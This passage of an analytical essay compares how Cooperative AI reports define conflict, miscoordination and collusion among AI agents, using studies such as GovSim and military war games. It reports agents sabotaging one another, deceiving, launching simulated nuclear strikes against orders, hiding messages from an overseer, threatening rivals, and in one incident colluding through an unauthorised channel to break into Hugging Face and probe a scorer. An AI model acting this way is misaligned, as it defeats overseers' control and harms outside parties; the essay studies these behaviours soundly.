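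Hammond had been a little more cautious in a December 2023 talk about the unfinished report, also titled *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. He said it made less sense to think about cooperation across the whole population in a constant-sum game, but that smaller groups could still cooperate. In the earlier example of three people dividing 100 by majority vote, two who could have shared it may fail to agree and both lose out. The scheme counts this as a failure only if one looks at the pair separately from the third person.

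The empty cell matters little if such settings are rare. Hammond and colleagues thought they were, as did Dafoe and colleagues in 2020, but both groups were giving an impression, not a measurement.

### Why they chose the word "conflict"

In the 2023 talk, Hammond described what goes wrong in mixed-motive settings as "cooperation failures, conflicts, tragedies of the commons, these sorts of things". In the 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues used "conflict" for all of these. They acknowledged in a footnote that people often use the word more narrowly, but chose it over "cooperation failure" to distinguish these cases from miscoordination, in which agents have the same objective.

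"Cooperation failure" would have been ambiguous, because miscoordination is a failure to cooperate too, and the report elsewhere describes it as the simplest kind. Clifton had also used the term in 2020 for a class that included coercion. The drawback of using "conflict" instead is that it covers both warfare and countries that compete to attract business by weakening their laws.

In one of the report's examples, which involves no hostility, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user could choose later and cancel the rest. One person doing this would gain a little, but if everyone did it, restaurants would be full of reservations that nobody meant to keep, and diners would struggle to find a table. People could always have done this by telephone, but it was too much trouble. Hammond and colleagues worried that AI could remove practical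 obstacles like this, which often keep selfish behaviour in check. In a more serious example, assistants that constantly move their users' money to the best offer could contribute to a bank run.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied publication, gives a short definition of conflict as a failure to cooperate "due to differing goals", which adds a cause that the full definition lacks. The hunters who settle for hares in Stag Hunt are in conflict by the full definition, although differing goals are not really what went wrong.

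### Miscoordination and the driving experiment

People rarely have identical objectives, and even footballers on the same team may each want to score the winning goal. But AI agents can have the same objective, most obviously when one company gives a large task to several of them. Hammond and colleagues also allowed for miscoordination between agents with nearly identical objectives, such as two self-driving cars on the same road, which would both lose far more in a crash than either could gain from a risky overtake. On a strict reading of their scheme, this is a mixed-motive setting and a crash would be conflict, but they accepted that the boundary is loose and that miscoordination can occur wherever agents have enough in common.

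The 2025 report includes an experiment on driving conventions to illustrate miscoordination. One copy of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, was trained on the American rule that drivers should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass. Another copy was trained on Indian rules, which require drivers to move left. A model that can interpret images then described road scenes to both copies. In every scene, an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind on a two-lane road. Each copy chose an action, such as changing lanes or keeping its speed, and the pair failed if their moves blocked the emergency vehicle's path.

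The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations. A pair of GPT-3.5 models without the specialised training failed in 2 of 40.

The design almost guarantees this very large difference, since two models that have learned to move to opposite sides will usually do so. Hammond and colleagues called the experiment simple and said it might not reflect real traffic, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. The experiment does show that a pair of agents can fail while each behaves correctly by its own standards, and that training that would have improved either model in its own country can make the two perform worse together.

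A single message would probably have solved the problem. The report points out that if agents have the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. Coordination is harder when agents can't communicate enough, perhaps because they have to act within a split second or must keep some information private. Agents that learn together may also be unable to tell whose action led to a good or bad result, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

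### Conflict over shared resources

The report's main example of a social dilemma between AI agents is GovSim, a simulation of shared resources. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used it to test 15 language models. In one scenario, five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses and fishing ends. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios, about a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

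If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so each agent can catch 120 tons over the year. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody catches any more. Each agent then ends up with 100 tons less than it could have had, so the outcome is far from the Pareto frontier.

Many models did this. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, for example, exhausted the resource in the first month of every run. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained it for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Hammond and colleagues wrote that even the most advanced models achieved only a 54% survival rate, which is generous to the group, since only GPT-4o came close to that figure.

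They connected the result to earlier research in which one agent's overuse leads others to take more, until the resource runs out. This can't explain the runs that collapsed in the first month, because the agents hadn't yet seen what anyone else would do. Piatti and colleagues instead attributed the result to most models' failure to work out the long-term effects of their actions. When they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way, the resource lasted significantly longer. Even a completely selfish agent would want the lake to survive the first month, so poor reasoning seems to have caused these early collapses more than clashing interests did.

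That makes GovSim an odd illustration. Hammond and colleagues planned to cover harm from agents' incompetence under risk factors, separately from the three kinds of failure. But they defined conflict by the setting and the outcome, and agents who empty a lake end up equally far from the frontier whether they did it by mistake or out of greed.

Another of the original experiments comes closer to a clash of interests. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish cooperation for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less. Discussion also reduced overuse by 21% in the main experiment.

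In a later study, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery write their own rules, and can penalise excessive catches, move fish from one agent to another, or expel a member. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the rate of whole-community survival by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to feed all five, it gave no advantage. The only way to keep everyone alive in that setting was to draw on fish the group had already saved, so without savings, good rules could only determine which agents starved.

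GovSim also gives every agent the same role and the same right to harvest, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, so it can't show what happens when some agents have power over others. Some papers use different terms from the 2025 report for such games. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes the overuse of a shared resource as a coordination failure, and *Theory of Scene* (2026) includes a no-discussion version of GovSim among its tests of coordination. Both would count as studies of conflict under the 2025 report's definitions.

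### Escalation in war games

The report's military example comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera and co-authors had five off-the-shelf language models play the leaders of eight simulated nations. According to a later paper, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each game lasted 14 simulated days and started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The nations responded to one another by choosing from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war.

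All the models escalated at first, even from the neutral start. None de-escalated over the course of a game, all tended towards arms races, and they escalated at unpredictable times. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, although they occurred with most of the models.

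Rivera and co-authors measured escalation, which is not quite conflict in the report's sense. An arms race is off the Pareto frontier if all sides would have been better off without it, as they usually would be. But establishing that requires knowing what each nation wanted and what else it could have had, and a count of aggressive moves doesn't show this.

Newer models have not clearly done better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also summarises a 2025 study of 12 models, including Claude 3.5, o1 and o3-mini. The models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to. In some cases they launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

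The tests have become more detailed too. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) uses seven crises that differ in time pressure, in whether the stakes are equal for both sides, and in whether there is an incentive to strike first. It scores 30 options on a scale, with 0 for returning all forces to their starting positions, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation, so it also tests situations where the main task is to reach an agreement.

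All of these are role-plays. A model that launches missiles in a simulation has learned from a great deal of writing about crises, much of it fiction in which missiles are launched. The results are a good reason not to give such decisions to a language model, but they are weaker evidence of how often a deployed system would escalate.

### Collusion and German petrol prices

Collusion traditionally means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, usually in breach of a law or rule. Hammond and colleagues broadened the concept for AI. They did not require intent, because it is hard to say what a simple pricing program intends. They also included cooperation between agents that share an objective, if people don't want them to pursue it together.

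Collusion is the only one of the three whose definition depends on what people outside the group want. Whether agents are in conflict depends on their own preferences. Price-fixing gives the firms what they want, so it counts as a failure only because their customers want something else.

The report's example is petrol in Germany, where software that sets prices automatically became widespread in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on competition in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred this from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt it may also differ from others in ways that affect their profits, so the economists relied on decisions by each brand's headquarters, which make its stations more likely to adopt the software regardless of local conditions.

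The figures in the 2025 report come from an earlier version of the research, which Assad and co-authors released in 2020. The figures are for margins, the difference between the pump price and the regional wholesale price. Adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did.

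Hammond and colleagues reported that margins in duopolies rose by 28% but omitted the condition that both stations had adopted the software. That condition is the best evidence that they were right to call it collusion. The gain appeared only when both competitors used the software, which suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut one another. If the software had raised profits by predicting demand better, a station should also have gained when its competitor had not adopted it or when it had no competitor. The published version found the same pattern in markets with three stations. The economists knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies, so the programs may have learned this without anyone instructing them to.

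### What better AI would change

Hammond and colleagues expected the three failures to respond differently to progress in AI. They thought better communication and reasoning about others would tend to solve miscoordination, although miscoordination could still be dangerous in the near term. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because in both cases what the agents want is in tension with what people want from them, and a more capable agent may be better at getting what it wants.

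They made a similar argument about bargaining with private information. General progress in AI may not prevent the rational gambles described earlier, because these result from the parties' incentives, not a lack of ability.

The report's evidence on collusion fits this view. In one experiment it describes, a language model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that another model could decode it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-2 could not do this. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 16% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-4 26%, although nobody had trained them for the task.

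The evidence on conflict is less consistent. In GovSim, the larger and more capable models of 2024 did best, as one would expect if the failures were mostly mistakes. But the report also describes an experiment in which models with similar initial capabilities cooperated at different rates. Populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models played a social dilemma over many generations, each of which could learn from the successful strategies of the last. Claude populations cooperated about 80–90% of the time, while GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini was frequently below 60%.

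The more recent *Draining the Energy Commons* cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, which supports the worry about conflict. It also cites evidence that capable models can fail to coordinate even when coordinating would require no sacrifice. If that evidence holds up, miscoordination may not disappear as quickly as Hammond and colleagues hoped.

Remedies for different failures can also work against each other. Letting agents talk freely is the obvious remedy for miscoordination, and it also helped in GovSim. But some proposals for preventing collusion would restrict agents' communication channels. Designers of multi-agent systems therefore have to decide which failure is the greater danger.

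### From a cause of conflict to a separate failure

Clifton's 2022 list of causes of conflict included private information, inability to commit and miscoordination. In the 2025 report, private information and commitment problems are risk factors that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion. For example, agents on the same team can miscoordinate because one knows something the others don't, and the same gap in knowledge can lead rivals into conflict.

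There are seven risk factors in all, and the authors stressed that the list is neither complete nor free of overlap. The other five are:

- Network effects, such as errors that grow as they pass between systems. In one of the report's experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, it answered factual questions about the original article, and its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth.
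- Selection pressures, meaning that training or the market may favour agents with harmful traits.
- Destabilising dynamics, such as the feedback loops between trading programs that contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.
- Emergent agency, in which a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security, which covers attacks that target or exploit groups of agents.

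Miscoordination moved the other way, from a cause of conflict to a separate type of failure. The table shows how each scheme classifies the same events.

| Event | 2022 series | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars with the same objective block an ambulance by moving to opposite sides | Costly conflict, caused by miscoordination | Miscoordination |
| Both drivers in Chicken dare, each expecting the other to swerve | Costly conflict, caused by miscoordination | Conflict |
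| Both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they can't make a binding promise | Costly conflict, caused by inability to commit | Conflict |

Clifton's definition in the 2022 series requires only that every agent involved would have preferred a different outcome, so the ambulance case counts as costly conflict. The 2025 report does not classify it as conflict, because the agents wanted the same thing.

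Hammond and colleagues still recognised that rivals can make incompatible choices when several peaceful settlements are possible, as in the game of Chicken, but they no longer had a separate term for this mechanism, which had earlier been called miscoordination. They discussed parties that make inconsistent demands on a resource and commitments that turn out to be incompatible, and named conflict as the possible result of both. The older usage survives in one place, where they described techniques for avoiding "miscoordination in mixed-motive settings", a combination that their own scheme does not include.

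Clifton argued in 2022 that incompatible commitments would remain a danger however good AI systems became at keeping promises and sharing information, and he classed this danger as miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues, Clifton among them, expected miscoordination to fade as AI systems improve, but this doesn't contradict his earlier claim because they used the term only for agents on the same side. Two rival systems that have each bound themselves to demand most of a territory are in conflict by the 2025 definition, so that expectation doesn't cover them.

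## What the 2025 definition counts and what it misses

Whether an outcome lies on the Pareto frontier depends only on how each party ranks the possible outcomes, so nobody has to decide whether one party's loss matters more than another's gain. This is the main argument for defining conflict by the frontier, and it is also why the 2025 definition leaves out some outcomes that most people would call conflict.

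### When one side wins

If A cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and B defects, A gets −3 and B gets 0. This outcome is on the Pareto frontier, so it doesn't count as conflict in the 2025 report, costly conflict in the 2022 series, or the kind of inefficiency Clifton wrote about in 2020.

Researchers who want to count exploitation as a failure can add up the payoffs. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the outcome with the highest total as the benchmark for a group of agents. If B exploits A, A gets −3 and B gets 0, a total of −3, while mutual cooperation gives each player −1, a total of −2. But the ranking depends on the scale. Payoffs represent only a player's own preferences, so multiplying all of B's payoffs by 3 leaves B's preferences unchanged. Mutual cooperation then gives −1 and −3, a total of −4, while exploitation still totals −3. The Pareto frontier contains the same outcomes on both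 scales. Anyone who uses totals has to decide how many of B's units equal one of A's, and the players' choices can't settle that.

The problem is easier if the payoffs are money that the players can transfer. A could then pay B 1.5 to cooperate, leaving A with −2.5 and B with 0.5, which is better for both than −3 and 0. So one-sided defection counts as conflict once payments are possible. The same is true of every game that meets Clifton's formal conditions for a social dilemma, because one of those conditions is that mutual cooperation has a higher total payoff than one-sided defection.

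*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put several copies of Claude in a shared codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage. If they wreck the codebase and none of them finishes, the 2025 definition counts this as conflict, because any finished conversion would have been better for one agent and no worse for the others. But if one agent disables its rivals without any loss to itself and finishes the job, the definition does not count this as conflict, because the outcome is on the Pareto frontier.

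The definition also leaves out most of what people object to in monopolies. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) warns that agents working for well-resourced users may consistently capture scarce goods such as appointment slots, and suggests that platforms could use caps or priority queues. If one user's agent books all ten appointments at a clinic and the user has a use for each, any cap makes that user worse off, so the original allocation was efficient. It would be inefficient only if the user left some of the appointments unused.

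*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns, in a single sentence on social dilemmas, that AI agents might deplete common resources or leave them accessible only to a few powerful actors. Under the report's definition, depletion is conflict, but concentrated access may not be. The report lists inequality between people with better and worse agents separately, as an ethical issue.

Separating destruction from injustice makes a definition of conflict easier to agree on. Two governments that disagree about who deserves a territory can both see that a war over it would destroy things they value, so both can accept a definition that covers only the destruction. They could not both accept one that also covered unjust borders, because they would disagree about which borders were unjust.

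### Threats that work

In Clifton's model of extortion, carrying out a threat is wasteful, but giving in to one only moves value from one side to the other. The same is true if A threatens B to get a territory worth 100. If B gives in, A ends up with 100 and B with 0, which is efficient. If B refuses and A ruins the territory, they might end up with −10 and −20, which counts as a failure in all three documents.

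Yet *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists coercion and extortion as instances of conflict, much as the 2020 agenda counted coercion as a cooperation failure. Its example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shows how far this list departs from the rule. Hammond and colleagues noted that ransomware is more effective if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the files. In the made-up figures below, the files are worth 100 to the victim, the attack costs the hacker 2 and disrupts the victim's business by 10, and the ransom is 60.

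| Outcome | Hacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no ransom, files lost | −2 | −110 |
| Attack, ransom paid, files restored | 58 | −70 |
| Victim hands over 60 without an attack | 60 | −60 |

A victim who doesn't trust the hacker won't pay, so the hacker would lose 2 by attacking and has no reason to. A hacker who can make a promise the victim trusts earns 58. The paid ransom is off the Pareto frontier only because the attack and the disruption used up 12 points, which the two would have saved if the victim had handed over the money without an attack. The 60 that changed hands doesn't affect whether the outcome counts as conflict. If a threat alone made victims pay, there would be no waste and therefore no conflict under this definition.

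Giving in to other threats is harmless or even useful, as when a factory stops polluting a river to avoid a fine. Distinguishing the regulator from the hacker requires a view about who is entitled to what, and the frontier doesn't provide one. Hammond and colleagues seem to have been aware of this. They noted that an agent able to bind itself can use that ability to threaten others or to refuse to give in to their threats, and that deciding which commitments are desirable is often as much a matter of principle as of consequences.

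Leaving out obeyed threats has a practical drawback, though. Anderson warned that training AI systems to compete might bring conflict, and cited Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing vending businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, it lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. When Anthropic removed this training and some business-specific training from a later model, the behaviour disappeared. None of this behaviour may count as conflict under the 2025 definition, because a refused refund moves money from a customer to the seller, a rival who gives in has obeyed a threat, and a cartel is collusion.

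### Indifferent parties and parties that profit

In the earlier example, two firms get 5 each when one could have had 6 at no loss to the other. This is conflict in the 2025 report but not costly conflict in the 2022 series. Both wordings are reasonable, since the firm that gets 5 either way has no reason to object to the change, but also no reason to help bring it about.

This seems minor with two parties but matters more as the number grows. In the earlier territory example, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and both prefer a 60–40 split. Suppose a neighbour, C, is equally well off either way. If C counts as one of the agents involved, the war is no longer costly conflict under the 2022 wording, because C doesn't prefer peace, but it is still conflict under the 2025 definition.

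Suppose that C sells weapons and earns 1 point from the war. Every peaceful split leaves C worse off, so the war lies on the frontier and isn't conflict by either definition, even though it destroys 20 points. Allowing payments again makes the war count as conflict, since A and B could give C 2 of the 20 points they save by avoiding it and keep the other 18.

### Losses without a fight

When both hunters in a stag hunt take hares, every document counts the outcome as a failure, and the strict 2025 rule classifies it as conflict. But the outcome fits the 2025 report's description of miscoordination just as well. The report describes miscoordination as a failure to achieve "a mutual and clear objective" and allows for it among agents whose interests are mostly but not entirely shared.

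The label matters because Hammond and colleagues expected better communication to reduce miscoordination, arguing that agents with the same goal have no reason to lie about their plans. That argument only partly applies to Clifton's Stag Hunt. If A announces that it will hunt the stag and B believes it, A does best by keeping its word, which gets it 3 instead of 2. But A would make the same announcement if it had already decided to take the hare, because it gets 2 if B hunts the stag and only 1 if B doesn't, so the announcement doesn't prove that A will cooperate.

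If a hunter who took the hare got 1 whatever the other did, A would gain nothing by lying, and the case would look much more like miscoordination. The strict rule counts both versions as conflict because the hunters' rankings still differ. Whether any agent could gain by lying about its plans might better predict which failures communication will fix.

The definitions also count some peaceful agreements as failures. Suppose A thinks a 60–40 split of the territory is fair and B thinks 50–50 is fair. Neither wants to reward the other for holding a convenient standard of fairness, so they settle on 50 for A and 40 for B and leave 10 unused. Each gets no more than the other thinks fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a bargaining method of roughly this kind. The result is off the frontier, so it is conflict by the 2025 definition and costly conflict by the 2022 one. In his footnote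 on the limits of the 2022 definition, Clifton used agents who follow Yudkowsky's method as an example of inefficiency without catastrophe.

### Which outcomes count as possible

The frontier depends on which outcomes are possible. Suppose A and B can reach only three outcomes: 10 for A and nothing for B, the reverse, or 4 each. Then 4 each is on the frontier, because neither of the others is better for both. If they can also toss a fair coin for the 10, each can expect 5, so 4 each is no longer on the frontier. Any lottery that gives A between a 40% and a 60% chance of the 10 would be better for both than 4 each. The 4 each could be the expected result of a war over a holy site worth 10, where each side has an even chance of winning and loses 1 by fighting.

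After the coin toss, though, the loser has 0 and would rather have had 4, so the toss is better for both sides only when judged by their prospects beforehand. Clifton used that standard in 2020 but judged by the actual outcome in 2022, and the 2025 definition doesn't specify which standard applies.

Like the lotteries discussed earlier, the toss works only if it is binding. The definition still has to treat an outcome as possible whenever the parties' actions could produce it, even if one of them would have no reason to act that way. If it excluded outcomes that require binding commitments, it would exclude mutual cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual defection, the standard example of a cooperation failure, would be on the frontier.

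*Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It studies social dilemmas between two agents that each choose whether to explore, and compares a bad equilibrium only with other outcomes that the agents could reach and keep to. A dilemma is "collective" if the alternative is better for the pair in total, and "Pareto" if it is better for each agent. Few of what the paper calls strict dilemmas were Pareto dilemmas, because reaching the better total usually required one agent to change its behaviour and accept a lower payoff. Nearly all dilemmas of the paper's two other kinds were Pareto dilemmas.

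The result for strict dilemmas suggests that many losses would no longer count as conflict if the frontier included only outcomes that self-interested agents would stick to. It doesn't mean that most bad outcomes lie on the frontier as defined, since that frontier also includes outcomes that nobody could sustain. This looser standard suits researchers who want to build better ways of making promises, because the losses it adds are losses that such promises could prevent. It is less suitable for assigning blame, since two governments can be in conflict by the 2025 definition even if no treaty available to them would have held.

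### People outside the game

Suppose two firms form a cartel that gives each of them 10 and leaves their buyers with 30. If they competed, the firms would get 5 each and the buyers 45. If only the firms count as players, the cartel is on the Pareto frontier and competition is not, so ordinary price competition is conflict under a literal reading of the 2025 definition. Hammond and colleagues avoid this absurd result by classifying the cartel as collusion.

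If the buyers count as players but nobody can make payments, both arrangements are efficient, because moving from either to the other hurts someone. *Institutional AI* refers to the "Pareto-superiority" of the outcome with the highest total payoff, but such an outcome need not be better for everyone. In this example, competition has the higher total, 55 against 50, yet leaves both firms worse off.

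If the buyers can pay the firms, the cartel is off the frontier, as price-fixing was in the earlier example. The buyers could give each firm 6 to compete, which would leave the firms with 11 each and the buyers with 33. Under the cartel, the buyers lose 15 points and the firms gain 10, and the cartel is inefficient only because nobody receives the other 5.

Buyers might reasonably refuse to pay firms to stop fixing prices. That such a deal is possible shows only that the cartel is wasteful, and one can establish this without deciding whether buyers matter more than shareholders. The 2025 definition of collusion does require that decision, because calling the cartel a failure on the grounds that the public doesn't want it puts the public's interests above the firms'. The definition of conflict avoids this kind of judgment.

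### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

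Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classified the incident as "unsanctioned coordination", with agents colluding in a setting meant to keep them independent. Under the 2025 scheme, the incident also counts as collusion because OpenAI did not want the agents to cooperate, whether their objectives were identical or only partly shared.

It is harder to say which of these they were. Each agent had its own task, but many were impossible, and the agents stuck on them shared an interest in fooling the automated scorer. Some agents risked failing their own task to take part in experiments that could produce useful information for everyone. An agent that cared only about its own score would have let the others take those risks. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that the agents didn't free-ride and that several volunteers ended their own runs early. Mother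 Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher, Andrew Hall, who was also struck by how far the agents put collective efforts above individual goals. Either the agents solved a social dilemma among themselves, or they had in effect adopted a common goal.

The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about numbers. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable, and Mother Jones reported that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack.

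If Hugging Face counts as a player, the incident may also be conflict. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would reject the answers they already had. They were wrong, and could have passed by submitting those answers. That would have been better for Hugging Face, and for the agents if they wanted a passing score. OpenAI would still have had worthless test results, but no break-in. So the attack was off the frontier for all three.

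This verdict is correct under the rule but not very useful. It relies on a fact the agents didn't know and treats undetected cheating as the missed opportunity. Collusion is the better description, because the danger came from how well the agents worked together.

The table classifies all of these cases. "Yes" means the outcome counts as an inefficiency of the kind the 2020 agenda was about, as costly conflict in the 2022 series, or as conflict in the 2025 report.

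| Case | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided defection (−3, 0) | No | No | No | Payments between the players |
| Threat obeyed (100, 0) | No, although the agenda lists coercion | No | No, although the report lists coercion | A cost of making the threat |
| Threat carried out (−10, −20) | Yes | Yes | Yes | A threatener who values the harm for its own sake |
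| (5, 5) when (6, 5) was possible | Probably | No | Yes | Sharing the gain, which makes it costly conflict |
| Both hunters take hares (1, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes by the rule, but miscoordination by the looser wording | Identical rankings, which make it miscoordination |
| (4, 4) when only (10, 0) and (0, 10) were also possible | Yes, if a lottery is available | Unclear | Unclear | Whether coin tosses count as possible outcomes |
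| Cartel (10, 10, and 30 for buyers) | No | No | Collusion | Counting buyers as players and allowing payments |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Not among the agents | Not among the agents | Collusion | Counting Hugging Face as a player |

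## What makes a conflict catastrophic

None of the definitions of conflict sets a minimum loss. Two hunters who each catch a hare when they could have caught a stag together are off the Pareto frontier, and so are two states that destroy each other's cities. But most researchers who used these definitions were worried about disasters, and they often wrote "catastrophic" or "existential" without stating how large a loss they meant.

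### Suffering as the measure

Clifton's 2020 agenda counted social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods among its "potentially-catastrophic" inefficiencies, so by its standard a slow loss can matter as much as a sudden one. For example, an arms race that destroys one unit of value per side each year does more damage in eleven years than a war that destroys ten units per side. But the agenda doesn't state how much loss is catastrophic, which makes one of its questions hard to answer.

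Which distribution of power is least at risk of catastrophic failures of cooperation depends on how much destruction counts as catastrophic. Suppose that over two centuries a world with two great powers would have one war, which destroyed half of everything, while a world with ten smaller powers would have ten wars that each destroyed 2%. If every war is a catastrophe, the world with two powers has one catastrophe and the world with ten powers has ten. If a war has to destroy a tenth of everything to count, the world with two powers still has one, but the world with ten powers has none.

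The agenda's preface ties the work to s-risks (suffering risks), which the Center on Long-Term Risk thought could arise through malevolence, accident or conflict. The Center thought threats against altruistic values might be a leading source of future suffering. Someone who cares about others can be threatened with harm to them, and those others suffer if the threatener follows through.

The Center on Long-Term Risk first defined s-risks as events that would cause far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. It changed the definition after the preface appeared, and its *S-risks*, the text of a 2017 talk, now begins with the revised version. The suffering must now be "cosmically significant", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses the same wording and lists three origins of s-risks: side effects of large-scale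 projects, deliberate harm by powerful agents, and processes in which no agent intervenes.

The first definition of an s-risk compared the suffering an event would cause with the suffering in Earth's past. A reader of the preface pointed out that settling a vast number of planets, each with about as much suffering as Earth has today, would seem to count as an s-risk, although many people would not call it a disaster. The revised definition compares the suffering with what people expect the future to contain. If they expect a million times as much suffering as in the past, an event that causes a hundred times as much as the past meets the first definition. It probably doesn't meet the second, because it adds only 0.01% to the expected total.

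It is less clear whether the expected total includes the event itself. Suppose an event would cause 1,000 units of suffering and nothing else would cause any. If the event has a 1% chance of happening, expected suffering is 10 units, and the event would cause 100 times that amount. If it has a 99% chance, expected suffering is 990 units, and the event would cause only 1% more. So if "significant" means far above expectation, the event qualifies when it is unlikely but not when it is nearly certain, which the Center can hardly have intended. The definition works better if "significant" means large relative to the expected total, since 1,000 is large relative to both 10 and 990.

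### Survival as the line

Five months after Clifton's agenda, Critch and Krueger (2020) set a much sharper threshold, human extinction, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They called an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far and people could not stop or reverse the change. They called a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive it.

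Critch and Krueger focused on extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. They left out other global catastrophes to avoid settling what counts as one, and they left out futures in which people survive but do badly, partly to avoid arguing about which futures those are. They did not decide whether humanity would be extinct if no biological people remained but digital copies of human minds kept running.

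Their threshold also depends more on loss of control than on deaths. After a transformative deployment, people might still undo the change. After a prepotent one, they can't undo it but might steer it. After a misaligned prepotent one, they can no longer prevent their own extinction. By this account, the decisive event could happen years before anyone dies.

Critch and Krueger include conflict in their scenarios as one of several causes of disaster, but they don't define it among their key concepts. In one scenario, people deploy a powerful AI system that they can survive, and then a conflict between humans destroys resources or the ability to coordinate. If the system doesn't adjust to their weakened state, it becomes unsurvivable even though the system itself hasn't changed. The conflict's death toll could be small and would be a poor measure of its importance.

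In another scenario, which involves hardly any fighting, autonomous corporations replace human ones, first in industries such as finance and manufacturing and later in mining and forestry, until they can sustain and expand an economy without people. Humans then have nothing to trade, and the corporations' waste or use of resources makes the Earth uninhabitable. If sparing humanity would have required the corporations to give something up, and humanity had nothing to offer in return, the outcome is on the Pareto frontier, so the extinction isn't conflict by the 2025 definition.

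Critch and Krueger thought an unstoppable transformation of the Earth would probably kill everyone unless its makers took great care, because people need oxygen, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines already work on Mars and under the sea. For the same reason, two AI systems at war could ruin the atmosphere with little damage to themselves, so their own losses would be a poor measure of the harm to people.

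### Flash wars and expected losses

Clifton and colleagues listed ARCHES, Clifton's 2020 agenda and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* as research agendas partly motivated by the danger of large-scale conflict involving AGI. Their own examples in 2022 were existentially catastrophic wars between AGIs that are becoming powerful at the same time, such as a "flash war", and wars between civilisations.

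They didn't explain "flash war", but the name recalls the 2010 flash crash, to which feedback between trading programs contributed. A flash war would presumably be a military equivalent, in which automated systems escalate before people can step in. Critch and Krueger had cited the flash crash and the First World War as evidence that people may fail to manage interactions between powerful technologies in time. As evidence for the opposite view, they cited the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-depleting chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. They did not predict which precedent AI would follow. Speed seems to be an important difference between the precedents, and a flash war would leave little time to negotiate.

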